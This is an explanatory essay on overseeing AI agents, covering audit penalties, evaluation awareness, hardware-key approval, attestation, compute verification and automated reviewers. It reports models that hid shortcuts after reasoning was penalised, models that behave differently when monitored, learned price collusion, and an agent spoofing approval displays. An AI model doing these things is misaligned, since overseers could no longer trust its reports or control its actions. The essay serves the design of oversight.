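The experiment supports adjusting rewards as the solver and auditor change, but it doesn't test random audits, because the auditor read every program the solver wrote. Ordinary software tests could also show whether each program was correct. An operator who can have people read only a few outputs, and who has no reliable way to settle disputes, has a harder problem.

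### Whether an AI system responds to penalties

A person considering fraud can foresee a fine. An AI system might respond to penalties through training, which makes penalised behaviour less common, or through foresight, if it predicts what will happen after an audit and acts accordingly. A deployed model that responds in neither way would behave the same at any audit rate. Audits would not deter it, but they could still measure its errors and show the operator what to fix.

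Some evidence suggests that penalties work through training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which software agents learned to set prices. Without intervention, the agents learned to keep prices high together. When the researchers added a penalty for charging more than the market average, this collusion declined as the penalty grew and nearly disappeared when the penalty was large.

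Penalties are harder to apply to agents already in use. An operator can take away an agent's tools or ban it from a platform, but Idowu and colleagues point out that someone can copy the agent, alter it slightly and redeploy it with a clean record. It is also hard to trace a violation to the part of training that produced it. Retraining the next version is probably the most practical penalty, but it can take months, and it affects only the kinds of violation that auditors have recognised.

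Training can also teach a model to hide violations from the auditor. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while becoming worse at finding the remaining shortcuts.

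In the inspection game, a penalty of this kind raises $f$ but lowers $q$. Suppose an operator raises the penalty from 9 to 19 times the gain, so the required $aq$ falls from 10% to 5%. If the auditor's chance of recognising a violation also drops from 80% to 20%, she must read 25% of cases instead of 12.5%. Google gave the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Operators can still penalise a shortcut they have confirmed from the code itself, although even that could teach a model to choose shortcuts that are harder to confirm.

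### Whether the system can recognise a check

Deterrence also fails if a system can tell when it is being audited. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the research behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

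The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the model can recognise a test, because the model would also have to suspect tests less often during ordinary work. If it suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work too, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from ordinary work. An agent that always thinks someone may be checking is also the easiest kind to deter.

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of audited cases but only 10% of ordinary ones, and an operator audits 10% of cases. When the model suspects nothing, the chance that the case is an audit is

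$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.04}{0.1 \times 0.04 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.5\%$$

A model that broke the rule only in those cases would face an audit rate of 0.5%, below the 10% needed to deter it in the first example. To raise the rate in unsuspected cases back to 10%, the operator would have to audit 71% of all cases.

This calculation applies to checks that look different from ordinary work while the agent is acting, such as staged tests with invented companies and planted temptations. It does not apply when the operator audits real work and selects the cases afterwards, because nothing marks those cases when the agent acts. The agent could still learn which kinds of work the operator rarely samples, so every kind needs some chance of being selected.

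The same problem can arise between training and use. If a model can distinguish the two, a penalty in training may teach it to behave well only there. Random audits of real work can reveal this if failures are common enough to appear in the sample. For a rare and irreversible action, such as deleting a company's records, a staged test may be the only safe way to see what the model would do, even though the model may detect the test.

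## Approval by a person who is physically present

Even if an operator never learns from audits whether an agent would delete the company's records, she can block the deletion until an authorised person touches a device that software cannot operate. Supporters value these physical checks mainly because they fail for different reasons than software does.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose a rule, a monitor and an approval window all run on the agent's computer, and each lets through 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, only one dangerous action in a million would get past all three. But an intruder, or an agent, that gained control of the computer could disable them together. If this happens with probability $c$, and each check otherwise fails with probability $q$, the chance that all three fail is

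$$c + (1-c)\,q^3$$

With $c$ = 0.1% and $q$ = 1%, this comes to about 0.1%, a thousand times as high as one in a million. A fourth check on the same computer would hardly change it. A person with a separate device who approved one dangerous action in ten would still cut it to 0.01%, provided that a compromised computer didn't make her more likely to approve one.

European payment law relies on the same idea. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks to combine at least two kinds of evidence from something the payer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a device) or is (such as a fingerprint). A breach of one must not make the others unreliable. If a single phone handles the evidence, the bank must limit the damage if that phone is compromised, for instance by keeping sensitive software in a separate secure area. For AI agents, Breckenridge,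 Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove in *I-HITL* that an approval procedure cannot guarantee a person's consent without a trusted device, or something equivalent, outside the agent's control.

### From request to signature

Before anyone can approve an action with a security key, she has to register it. The key creates a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The server stores the public key with her account. An approval then takes five steps:

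1. The agent asks a payment server to send \$50,000 to a supplier.
2. The server holds the payment and sends a challenge, which is a value the key must sign.
3. The person reads the request and touches her security key.
4. The key signs a reply that covers the challenge, the website's address and a record of the touch.
5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and releases the payment.

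A fresh challenge prevents anyone from reusing an earlier approval, and the address prevents a fake website from collecting a signature and using it on the real site.

The signed reply records user presence (a touch) and user verification (a fingerprint, PIN or similar gesture) as separate yes-or-no flags. By default, the W3C standard treats verification as preferred rather than required, so a server that keeps this setting may receive a reply based on a touch alone. For high-stakes actions, the server should require verification and reject any reply in which the verification flag is not set.

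Even the second flag does not identify a particular person. W3C notes that several people may enrol fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. The standard also allows an authenticator to be ordinary software on a general-purpose computer, so an operator who wants a physical device has to ask for an attestation when the user registers.

### Binding the approval to one action

In an ordinary login, the challenge is random and unrelated to what happens next. If a server treated a login as approval for a payment, the agent could change the amount after the person touched her key. The server can prevent this by deriving the challenge from the payment.

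It first writes the action in a fixed format and calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any character of the action changes. It combines this hash with details such as the approver, a random number and an expiry time, then hashes the result to produce the challenge:

$$\text{challenge} = H\bigl(H(\text{action}),\ \text{approver},\ \text{random number},\ \text{expiry}\bigr)$$

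Before sending the money, the server recalculates the hash from the payment it is about to make. If somebody has changed \$50,000 to \$500,000, the hashes no longer match and the server rejects the payment.

In payment law, this is called dynamic linking. Under the European Commission's regulation, the payer must be told the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Changing either makes the code invalid, and the bank may accept each code only once. The regulation's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) lists digital signatures as an acceptable method.

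The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code must cover the total amount and the list of payees. Read literally, the rule does not require the code to cover how much each payee receives, so someone could move money from one approved supplier to another without invalidating the code. If an operator lets people approve an agent's actions in batches, the signature should cover every item.

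The European Union is replacing its payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted the new texts on 29 October 2026. But most of the new regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

A weaker form of binding stores the link between the signature and the action in a database. *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* (da Silva, 2026) gives the blockchain company Tempo's account of how its staff approve code changes with the fingerprint readers on their laptops. The signed message contains an approval number, the decision, the time and an identifier for the signing key. Tempo's server records which code change the approval number refers to. The server can therefore block an unapproved change, but an outside auditor would have to trust Tempo's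 records to know what the person had approved.

### A display the agent does not control

Binding ensures that the server carries out the action the person signed, but she may have signed something other than what she saw. If the agent controls her laptop, the screen could show a \$500 payment to a regular supplier while the security key receives the challenge for a \$50,000 payment to a stranger. When she touches the key, it produces a valid signature for the larger payment.

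Most security keys have no screen, so under W3C's standard the computer shows the prompts. The person then has a separate device but still bases her decision on what the compromised computer shows her. In the earlier calculation, she would approve nearly every dangerous action whenever the computer was compromised, and the chance that all the checks fail would return to about 0.1%.

A phone or a security device with its own screen can solve this if the server sends it the payment details and the agent cannot control it. Payment law requires banks to protect the authenticity of the information displayed to the payer from when the system generates the code until the payer uses it.

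Tempo's prompt appears on the developer's laptop and shows the repository, the proposed change and its version. The private key is stored in a protected chip that signs only with a fingerprint, and the key stops working if anyone changes the enrolled fingerprints. This protects well against software that tries to approve a change by itself, but less well against software that misleads the developer about what she is approving.

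### Schemes for AI agents

IBM, the login-software company Auth0 and Yubico combine several of these steps. In their scheme, an IBM agent proposes an action and a policy engine checks whether it needs approval. Routine actions go ahead. For a high-risk action, Auth0 sends the person in charge a request through a separate channel, describing the action, such as a \$500,000 transfer to a named vendor. If the policy calls for the highest assurance, that person approves by tapping a YubiKey.

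Kaul suggests requiring approval through a physical device for high-stakes actions: transfers above a set amount, dealings with new counterparties, access to very sensitive documents, changes to critical production systems, and security actions that could interrupt a service.

The vendors claim that nobody can replay an approval or manipulate it remotely, and that each approval belongs to a specific verified person. The last claim depends on whether the server requires user verification. Kaul does not say whether the key's signature covers the amount and payee, and reports no test of how many harmful requests approvers reject.

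Other companies are selling similar products. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents and Proof is developing signed authorisations.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a more detailed public design. It defines a receipt that lets an auditor check, without contacting the company that ran the approval service, which registered key approved which exact action. The document is an Internet-Draft, which its author can replace at any time and which expires after six months, so it is not yet a standard. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format.

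In one of its examples, an agent asks to release a \$2.4 million wire transfer. The request needs two approvals and expires after 15 minutes. An approver signs about three and a half minutes after the request, and the system records the authorisation as used 22 seconds later, after which nobody can use it again within that system.

Schrock's draft also requires the approver's software to build the description she reads from the exact action she is about to sign, not from a description supplied separately. Her signature can also cover a hash of that description. Schrock acknowledges that these measures still do not prove that the text reached the screen unaltered.

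The agent can select a reason for its request (irreversibility, size, uncertainty, novelty, lack of authority or a fixed rule) and add an explanation of up to 280 characters. The approver's signature covers both, but they are still only the agent's claims. An operator might reasonably show them below the payment details, because a persuasive explanation could distract the approver from a wrong payee.

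Two other rules concern trust in the organisation that runs the service. If the server cannot obtain information it needs, such as whether a key is still valid, it must treat the result as undetermined rather than as an approval. The organisation also must not have sole control of the list of approvers' keys, because it could register its own key under somebody else's name. EMILIA Protocol checks the protocol's rules with formal models. Such models can show that a signature covers the right action, but not that the person read what they signed.

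### What a touch leaves open

W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but a security key can detect only the touch, fingerprint or PIN. Schrock accordingly lists comprehension, legality and safety among the things a receipt does not establish.

In the earlier example of an agent's day, the monitor escalated nine dangerous actions and the reviewer stopped half of them, or 4.5. Giving her a security key changes neither figure, because the key only prevents software from approving an action in her name. If software could forge her approval for 5% of the actions she would reject, she would stop about 4.3 without the key and 4.5 with it. Helping her catch 60% of the dangerous actions instead of 50% would do more, raising the number she stops to 5.4.

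If the agent's computer is compromised, software might forge every approval. She would then stop nothing without the key but would still stop 4.5 with it, assuming that her display is reliable. The case for physical approval therefore depends much more on the rare days when the computer is compromised than on ordinary ones.

Supporters reply that operators can make it easier for the person to pay attention. The simplest way is to ask her less often, since frequent requests encourage habitual approval. Payment law, for example, lets banks skip the full check for remote payments of up to €30, as long as the exempted payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Banks may also skip it for payments to a supplier on the payer's trusted list, though the payer must pass the full check to add the supplier.

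The trusted list works well if adding a supplier is the risky decision, but less well if an agent can send a familiar supplier ten times the usual amount. An operator should therefore combine the list with a spending limit. Any exemption also lets some actions take effect without a person examining them first.

Another answer is a clearer display, which works for actions that fit on a screen. A prompt for a payment can show the amount, the payee and perhaps a warning that the bank cannot reverse it. But a code change may run to thousands of lines, and a reader cannot learn what the code does from its version identifier. In Tempo's procedure, the developer first approves the change on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the fingerprint then confirms that the approval was hers. She has to read the code carefully before the prompt appears, and the fingerprint cannot show whether she did.

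### Two-person rules and quorums

A second approver may notice what the first one missed. Under a two-person rule, both must approve before the action can go ahead. A quorum rule extends this to larger groups by requiring approval from any $m$ of $n$ approvers. If each approver is independently available 90% of the time, two particular approvers are both available 81% of the time, while at least two of three are available 97% of the time.

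However, a larger group may be worse at catching mistakes. The table covers the case where all the approvers answer, they make mistakes independently, and a refusal does not cancel the request.

| Chance that one approver accepts a bad action | Accepted when both of two must approve | Accepted when any two of three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 86.4% | 75% | 95% |

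The last row uses the error rate from Anthropic's test with planted commands. With approvers that careless, asking three people and accepting any two approvals is worse than asking one, because the third person gives the bad action another chance to pass. An operator can avoid this by letting a single refusal block the action. The first two people to answer would then both have to approve, which gives the same results as the middle column. Schrock's draft makes a signed refusal final.

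The draft also prevents whoever proposed an action from approving it, and requires the approvers to be different people. All the signatures must contain the same random value, so nobody can assemble a quorum from approvals given on separate occasions. The approvers should decide separately, as under the EU's rule for biometric matches, and preferably on different devices, since one misleading summary could fool them both.

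A quorum also protects against theft. If an action requires three of seven keys, a thief needs three of them, and the group can still act with four people absent.

### The ceremony for the internet's root keys

The people who manage the internet's root keys use one of the best-documented physical approval procedures, which requires a quorum of three people out of seven. The keys protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A forged answer could send someone to a fake bank website, so DNS operators sign their answers. *Inside the Room*, published by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, explains that a top-level key, called the key signing key, signs a working key, which signs the data at the root of the DNS.

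The top-level key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that the operators keep in secure facilities. IANA, the ICANN function that manages this key, requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate a module under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The officers must come from separate organisations that are not affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign, the company that manages the working key. Staff from ICANN and Verisign also attend the key signing ceremonies, along with external auditors and sometimes guests, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

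A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next calendar quarter. At the ceremony, participants use the top-level key to sign those keys. Verisign's systems can then sign root data with the working key throughout the quarter without bringing the officers back.

Ceremonies typically take place four times a year. The first three of 2026 were on 11 February, 30 April and 12 August, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). The August ceremony was scheduled for four hours in El Segundo, California, and authorised automated signing for the 92 days from October to December. The operators had reserved the following day as a backup, and still had seven weeks before the new quarter began.

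IANA published the August script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system, so anyone can compare what the participants planned with what they did. The logs also cover several versions of the coming quarter, including replacing the top-level key as planned, delaying the replacement and reversing it. Because these alternatives are prepared in advance, the operators can change course without reassembling the officers at short notice.

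The ceremony itself can go wrong. LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* describes the first ceremony in a Crypto Officer's two years in the role that went entirely according to the script. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that the pandemic forced organisers to replace in-person ceremonies with remote attendance in 2021. A rule that requires people to travel to a room fails when they cannot travel, even if every computer works.

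An AI operator could copy the schedule by having three officers meet each quarter to approve an agent's software version, spending limit and list of payees. The agent could then work within those limits without further physical approvals. The officers at a root-key ceremony can approve keys without inspecting the data that Verisign will later sign with them because the working key has a narrow task. But an agent allowed to spend up to \$10,000 at a time could make a thousand bad payments before the next meeting, so the officers would also need to limit its total spending and give somebody the power to withdraw its permission at once.

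## Attesting and inspecting the hardware that runs an AI

Three officers can approve an agent's software version each quarter, but they need to know that its computers are running that version. The operator's word is weak evidence, because an operator who had replaced the software would still claim to be running the approved version. Remote attestation gives the officers a hardware-signed report of what software is running, and the operator should be unable to forge that report.

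### From a key in the chip to a verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual roles. An attester is a machine that produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares this evidence with reference values, which describe approved hardware and software. A relying party bases a decision on the verdict. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the parts of the machine that nothing else can check.

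Suppose a payment server accepts an AI agent's requests only from a machine that runs an approved monitor. The payment server is the relying party, and the check works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the machine's chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the monitor.
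3. The payment server sends a random number. The machine returns this number and the hashes in a report, signed with a key that traces back to the one in the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, then compares the hashes with the reference values.
5. The payment server reads the verdict and accepts or refuses the agent's request.

The order in step 2 matters because a program that has not yet started cannot alter its own measurement. No earlier program can measure the code in read-only memory, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that code. Like a security key's challenge, the random number stops the operator from reusing an old report.

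AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which now have their own attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works in NVIDIA's chips. Each GPU has a unique identity key fused into its hardware. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports. A report contains 64 measurement records. The verifier downloads the reference values from NVIDIA, checks that nobody has revoked the certificates, and rejects the GPU if a measurement does not match its reference value.

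A GPU receives data and instructions from an ordinary processor, so it is not a complete protected environment by itself. Intel (2026) therefore offers a service that attests the processor together with up to eight GPUs per request. By default, the service forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's own verification service and issues no verdict if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. During an outage, the payment server would have to refuse the agent's requests or accept some without being able to check them.

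### What a valid report shows

NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The GPU entries in Intel's sample report give the chip's type and unique number, its driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is disabled, but not which AI model the GPU is running. For attestation to cover the model, an operator has to make sure that the attested software also hashes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

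A matching hash shows that the file is identical to the approved one, but not that the file should have been approved. Birkholz and colleagues write of attested systems being in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and whoever sets the reference values decides what counts as good. An approved monitor with a miss rate of 40% would still pass attestation.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests that an agent's answer went through a particular public safety filter. Verification failed, as it should, in all 210 trials in which they altered the filter's code, the report or the answer. But the content filter they used recognised only 54% of the unsafe material in their test, so the rest would have passed with valid proof that the filter had run. They warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof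 of safety.

The filter's own model also ran on an outside provider's servers. The attested program specified which service to call, but users still had to trust the provider to run the right model. The hashes also describe the software only as the machine loaded it, so they may still match if somebody later exploits a flaw in the monitor. Schrock adds that attesting a platform does not show that a named person authorised an action; that requires the separate signatures described in the previous section.

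Attestation can help oversight by ensuring that a check actually runs. In an earlier example, a monitor escalated 81% of dangerous actions instead of 90% because of gaps in its coverage. If the payment server rejected every request that lacked proof of the monitor's examination, and all traffic went through the monitor as a result, the share would return to 90%, but raising it further would require a better monitor.

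### Cheap reports, costly trust

Once the hardware is in place, attestation is fast enough to use all the time. Jin and colleagues produced a report in about 98 milliseconds and checked it in 5. Running the software in a protected environment adds more overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared an eight-GPU server's output with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by about 1% to 3% when the server was running trained models, and by 10% to 13% when it was training models. Poor configuration could raise the loss to 30% or 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection was secure.

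Attested AI services are further behind. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference, meaning protected and verifiable use of a trained model, as "near-term". Several cloud companies have the necessary infrastructure, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not document offering it to customers as a service. The paper estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attested inference.

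The larger problem is physical security. People with physical access to attestation hardware have defeated it, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, already treated this weakness as common knowledge among hardware specialists. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, the trend has been towards protected environments that run with very little slowdown, even if they are less resistant to physical attack. Hardware vendors and cloud operators therefore offer these environments together, and the customer relies on the cloud company to guard the building.

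That arrangement is reasonable if the customer is worried about hackers. It is much weaker if she is worried about the cloud company, and it fails between rival states, because the state that might cheat controls the building. Shavit proposes sending inspectors. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspector, especially if the chip came in packaging that shows when anyone has opened it. Software can then read every report, while people examine enough of the chips and seals to justify trusting the reports.

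### Shavit's proposal

Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify compliance with limits on training large AI models. This training uses hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to do without leaving traces.

Under the proposal, each chip's firmware would copy the weights in its memory and record a hash of them. It would do this at random moments, because on a fixed schedule the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would select chips at random and ask the owner for the transcript behind each recorded hash. The two sides would then check, on a computing cluster they both trusted, that the training described in the transcript produces those weights.

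An inspector could examine the chip at the data centre or at a neutral site where the owner sends it. She would confirm its serial number, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold it, then read its log and look for tampering. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an undeclared stock.

How many chips would inspectors have to examine? Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as NVIDIA's H100, and a forbidden training run of about $10^{25}$ operations. Over 30 days, that run would need about 1,270 chips. If each chip made a copy every ten days on average, 95% of them, or about 1,210, would hold at least one incriminating hash. By the sampling formula for random audits, a 90% chance of selecting at least one requires

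$$10^7\left(1-0.1^{1/1{,}210}\right)\approx 19{,}000$$

chips every 30 days, or about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

The number depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. Shavit gives the following figures for chips as fast as an H100, again with a 90% chance of detection within 30 days.

| Operations in the training run | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
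|---|---|---|
| $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 771 | 77,200 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspection is therefore practical for the largest training runs but not for small ones. Faster chips make it harder because a violator needs fewer of them. Better algorithms also make it harder because they reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

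Shavit presented the proposal as a design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. There was also no reliable way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate, so owners would need a way to exempt some chips from logging. Once a forbidden model exists, people can copy it and run it on ordinary computers that nobody inspects.

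### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that declared computing was what its owner claimed and checking that there was no undeclared computing. The second task covers both hidden work in known data centres and undeclared data centres.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips like those in Shavit's example. They provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the forbidden run needs about 917,000. If the verifier can confirm 7 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 200,000 are not enough for the forbidden run.

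This suits a scheme that combines easy checks with more demanding ones, because software can add up all the entries while the verifier re-runs only a sample. The re-runs are informative only if the same calculation gives the same answer each time. AI chips produce small rounding differences that can look like noise, and an operator could blame real discrepancies on them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that a verifier can exactly reproduce the outputs of modern systems for running trained models if it knows the hardware, the software, the weights and how the operator grouped requests into batches.

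Training is harder to check. *OVIG* (2026) reports that exact replay is hard to achieve in training systems built for speed, and proposes accepting small differences within a measured tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces how much computation must be repeated. The provider records the values passing between blocks of a model's layers and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer can later choose a block, and protected hardware recalculates only that block.

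According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), protected hardware is fast but requires trust in its vendor, while replaying stored checkpoints takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems, but the computation they require is the main obstacle. Rival states that check each other by re-running computations also need a data centre that both consider secure enough to hold their secret models, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates methods for proving how a model was trained as still needing research and development.

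### Meters and network taps

Other researchers want to avoid trusting the AI chips at all. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. Using only this measurement, they distinguished training from running trained models and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time with a detector that had not been trained on that disguise. For three of the four, the detector still identified training at least 99% of the time.

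Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, applied the idea to the power supply of a whole facility. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm a day across 1,000 honest data centres. In small training experiments, the disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result.

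These results go some way towards solving Shavit's problem of recognising training. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ever ran. If an operator declares a month of customer-service work and uses the electricity for something else, the total power use may still look right, so the verifier needs to re-run some of the declared work.

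*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's network instead. A device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random and has the corresponding data checked in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, but they would almost certainly miss a single false record among a billion.

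Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Nobody has built it, and it works only if all communication passes through it. Someone has to watch the building for hidden antennas or extra cables, so even this scheme depends on a physical-world check.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on physical checks the most. Participating countries would accept continuous verification at declared computing sites, including by inspectors in person. If inspectors could not establish that chips complied with the treaty, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or another approved method would confirm that they stayed off. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is calculating, but the owner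 loses all use of the chip.

The draft treaty would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and more automated monitoring. It cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but could not enter the factories or the vehicles.

### Agreements between rivals and individual decisions

Supporters see hardware checks as the firmest basis for agreements between rivals. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification would let countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that others were keeping them. A government has little reason to believe a rival's description of its own software, but chips, electricity and buildings are hard to fake at scale. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent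 layers of verification. One would use security features in the chips, two would use outside devices such as network taps and power meters, and three would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

These hardware checks are still mostly a plan. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The three layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Results since then are encouraging, although the power measurements come from one GPU and a simulation. For now, the case for hardware checks is strongest for rules about very large training runs, where a violator has to use many chips for a long time and inspectors need to find only one of those chips.

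Chip inspections would be of little use for checking individual decisions. An AI system might recommend a military strike after a few seconds of work on one server. Shavit's inspectors would examine about one chip in 500 each month, so they would almost certainly miss it. Even if they picked the right chip, they could use its log to help establish which model had run, but not whether the target was a barracks or a school.

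The objection that hardware checks verify the wrong thing is therefore right about whether a particular decision was sound, but less convincing about the procedure around it. Suppose the United States and China built on their leaders' November understanding by agreeing that launch software must refuse to act without signatures from two officers. Attestation could show that a declared launch computer was running software with that rule, and inspectors could check its seals. Neither check would reveal an undeclared second computer or show whether the officers had thought about the strike before they signed.

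## The case for automated reviewers in place of human approval

Someone approving a coding agent's hundredth command of the afternoon may not read it, though an officer asked to authorise a missile launch probably would read the order. Supporters of automated review therefore want a second model to make most routine approval decisions. People would set an agent's boundaries in advance and handle the few cases the second model cannot settle.

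OpenAI and Anthropic both offer automated review in place of human approval and use it themselves. By April 2026, most of OpenAI's internal use of its Codex desktop app went through an automated reviewer, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Anthropic staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, the equivalent in its coding agent, Claude Code. As of late November, Anthropic's documentation lists auto mode as the default on every plan when Claude Code runs in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

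### How users respond to constant prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they are willing to push back. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

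The ways users avoid permission prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

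Users seem to waive approval more often as they gain experience. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic research in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

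These shortcuts limit what manual approval can achieve. If a share $b$ of sessions runs without prompts, and people stop a share $r$ of the dangerous actions in the rest, the share they stop overall is

$$(1-b)\,r$$

provided that dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions. With $b$ at 25%, even perfect reviewers would stop only 75%. An automated reviewer that ran in every session and caught 83%, as Anthropic's did in its March test, would stop more.

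However, Anthropic advises users to switch off the prompts only in isolated environments, and users who follow this advice risk less in sessions without prompts. The calculation also supports automated review only as a default for a large group. Someone who reads every prompt carefully has a $b$ of zero and might catch more than 83% herself.

### How auto mode decides

In the March design, Claude Code takes an action through these steps until one of them settles it:

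1. A fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and the user's own rules can allow other actions. Auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review.
3. A classifier, which is a separate model acting as the monitor, makes a quick yes-or-no decision about everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its instructions are to err towards blocking.
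4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it answers.

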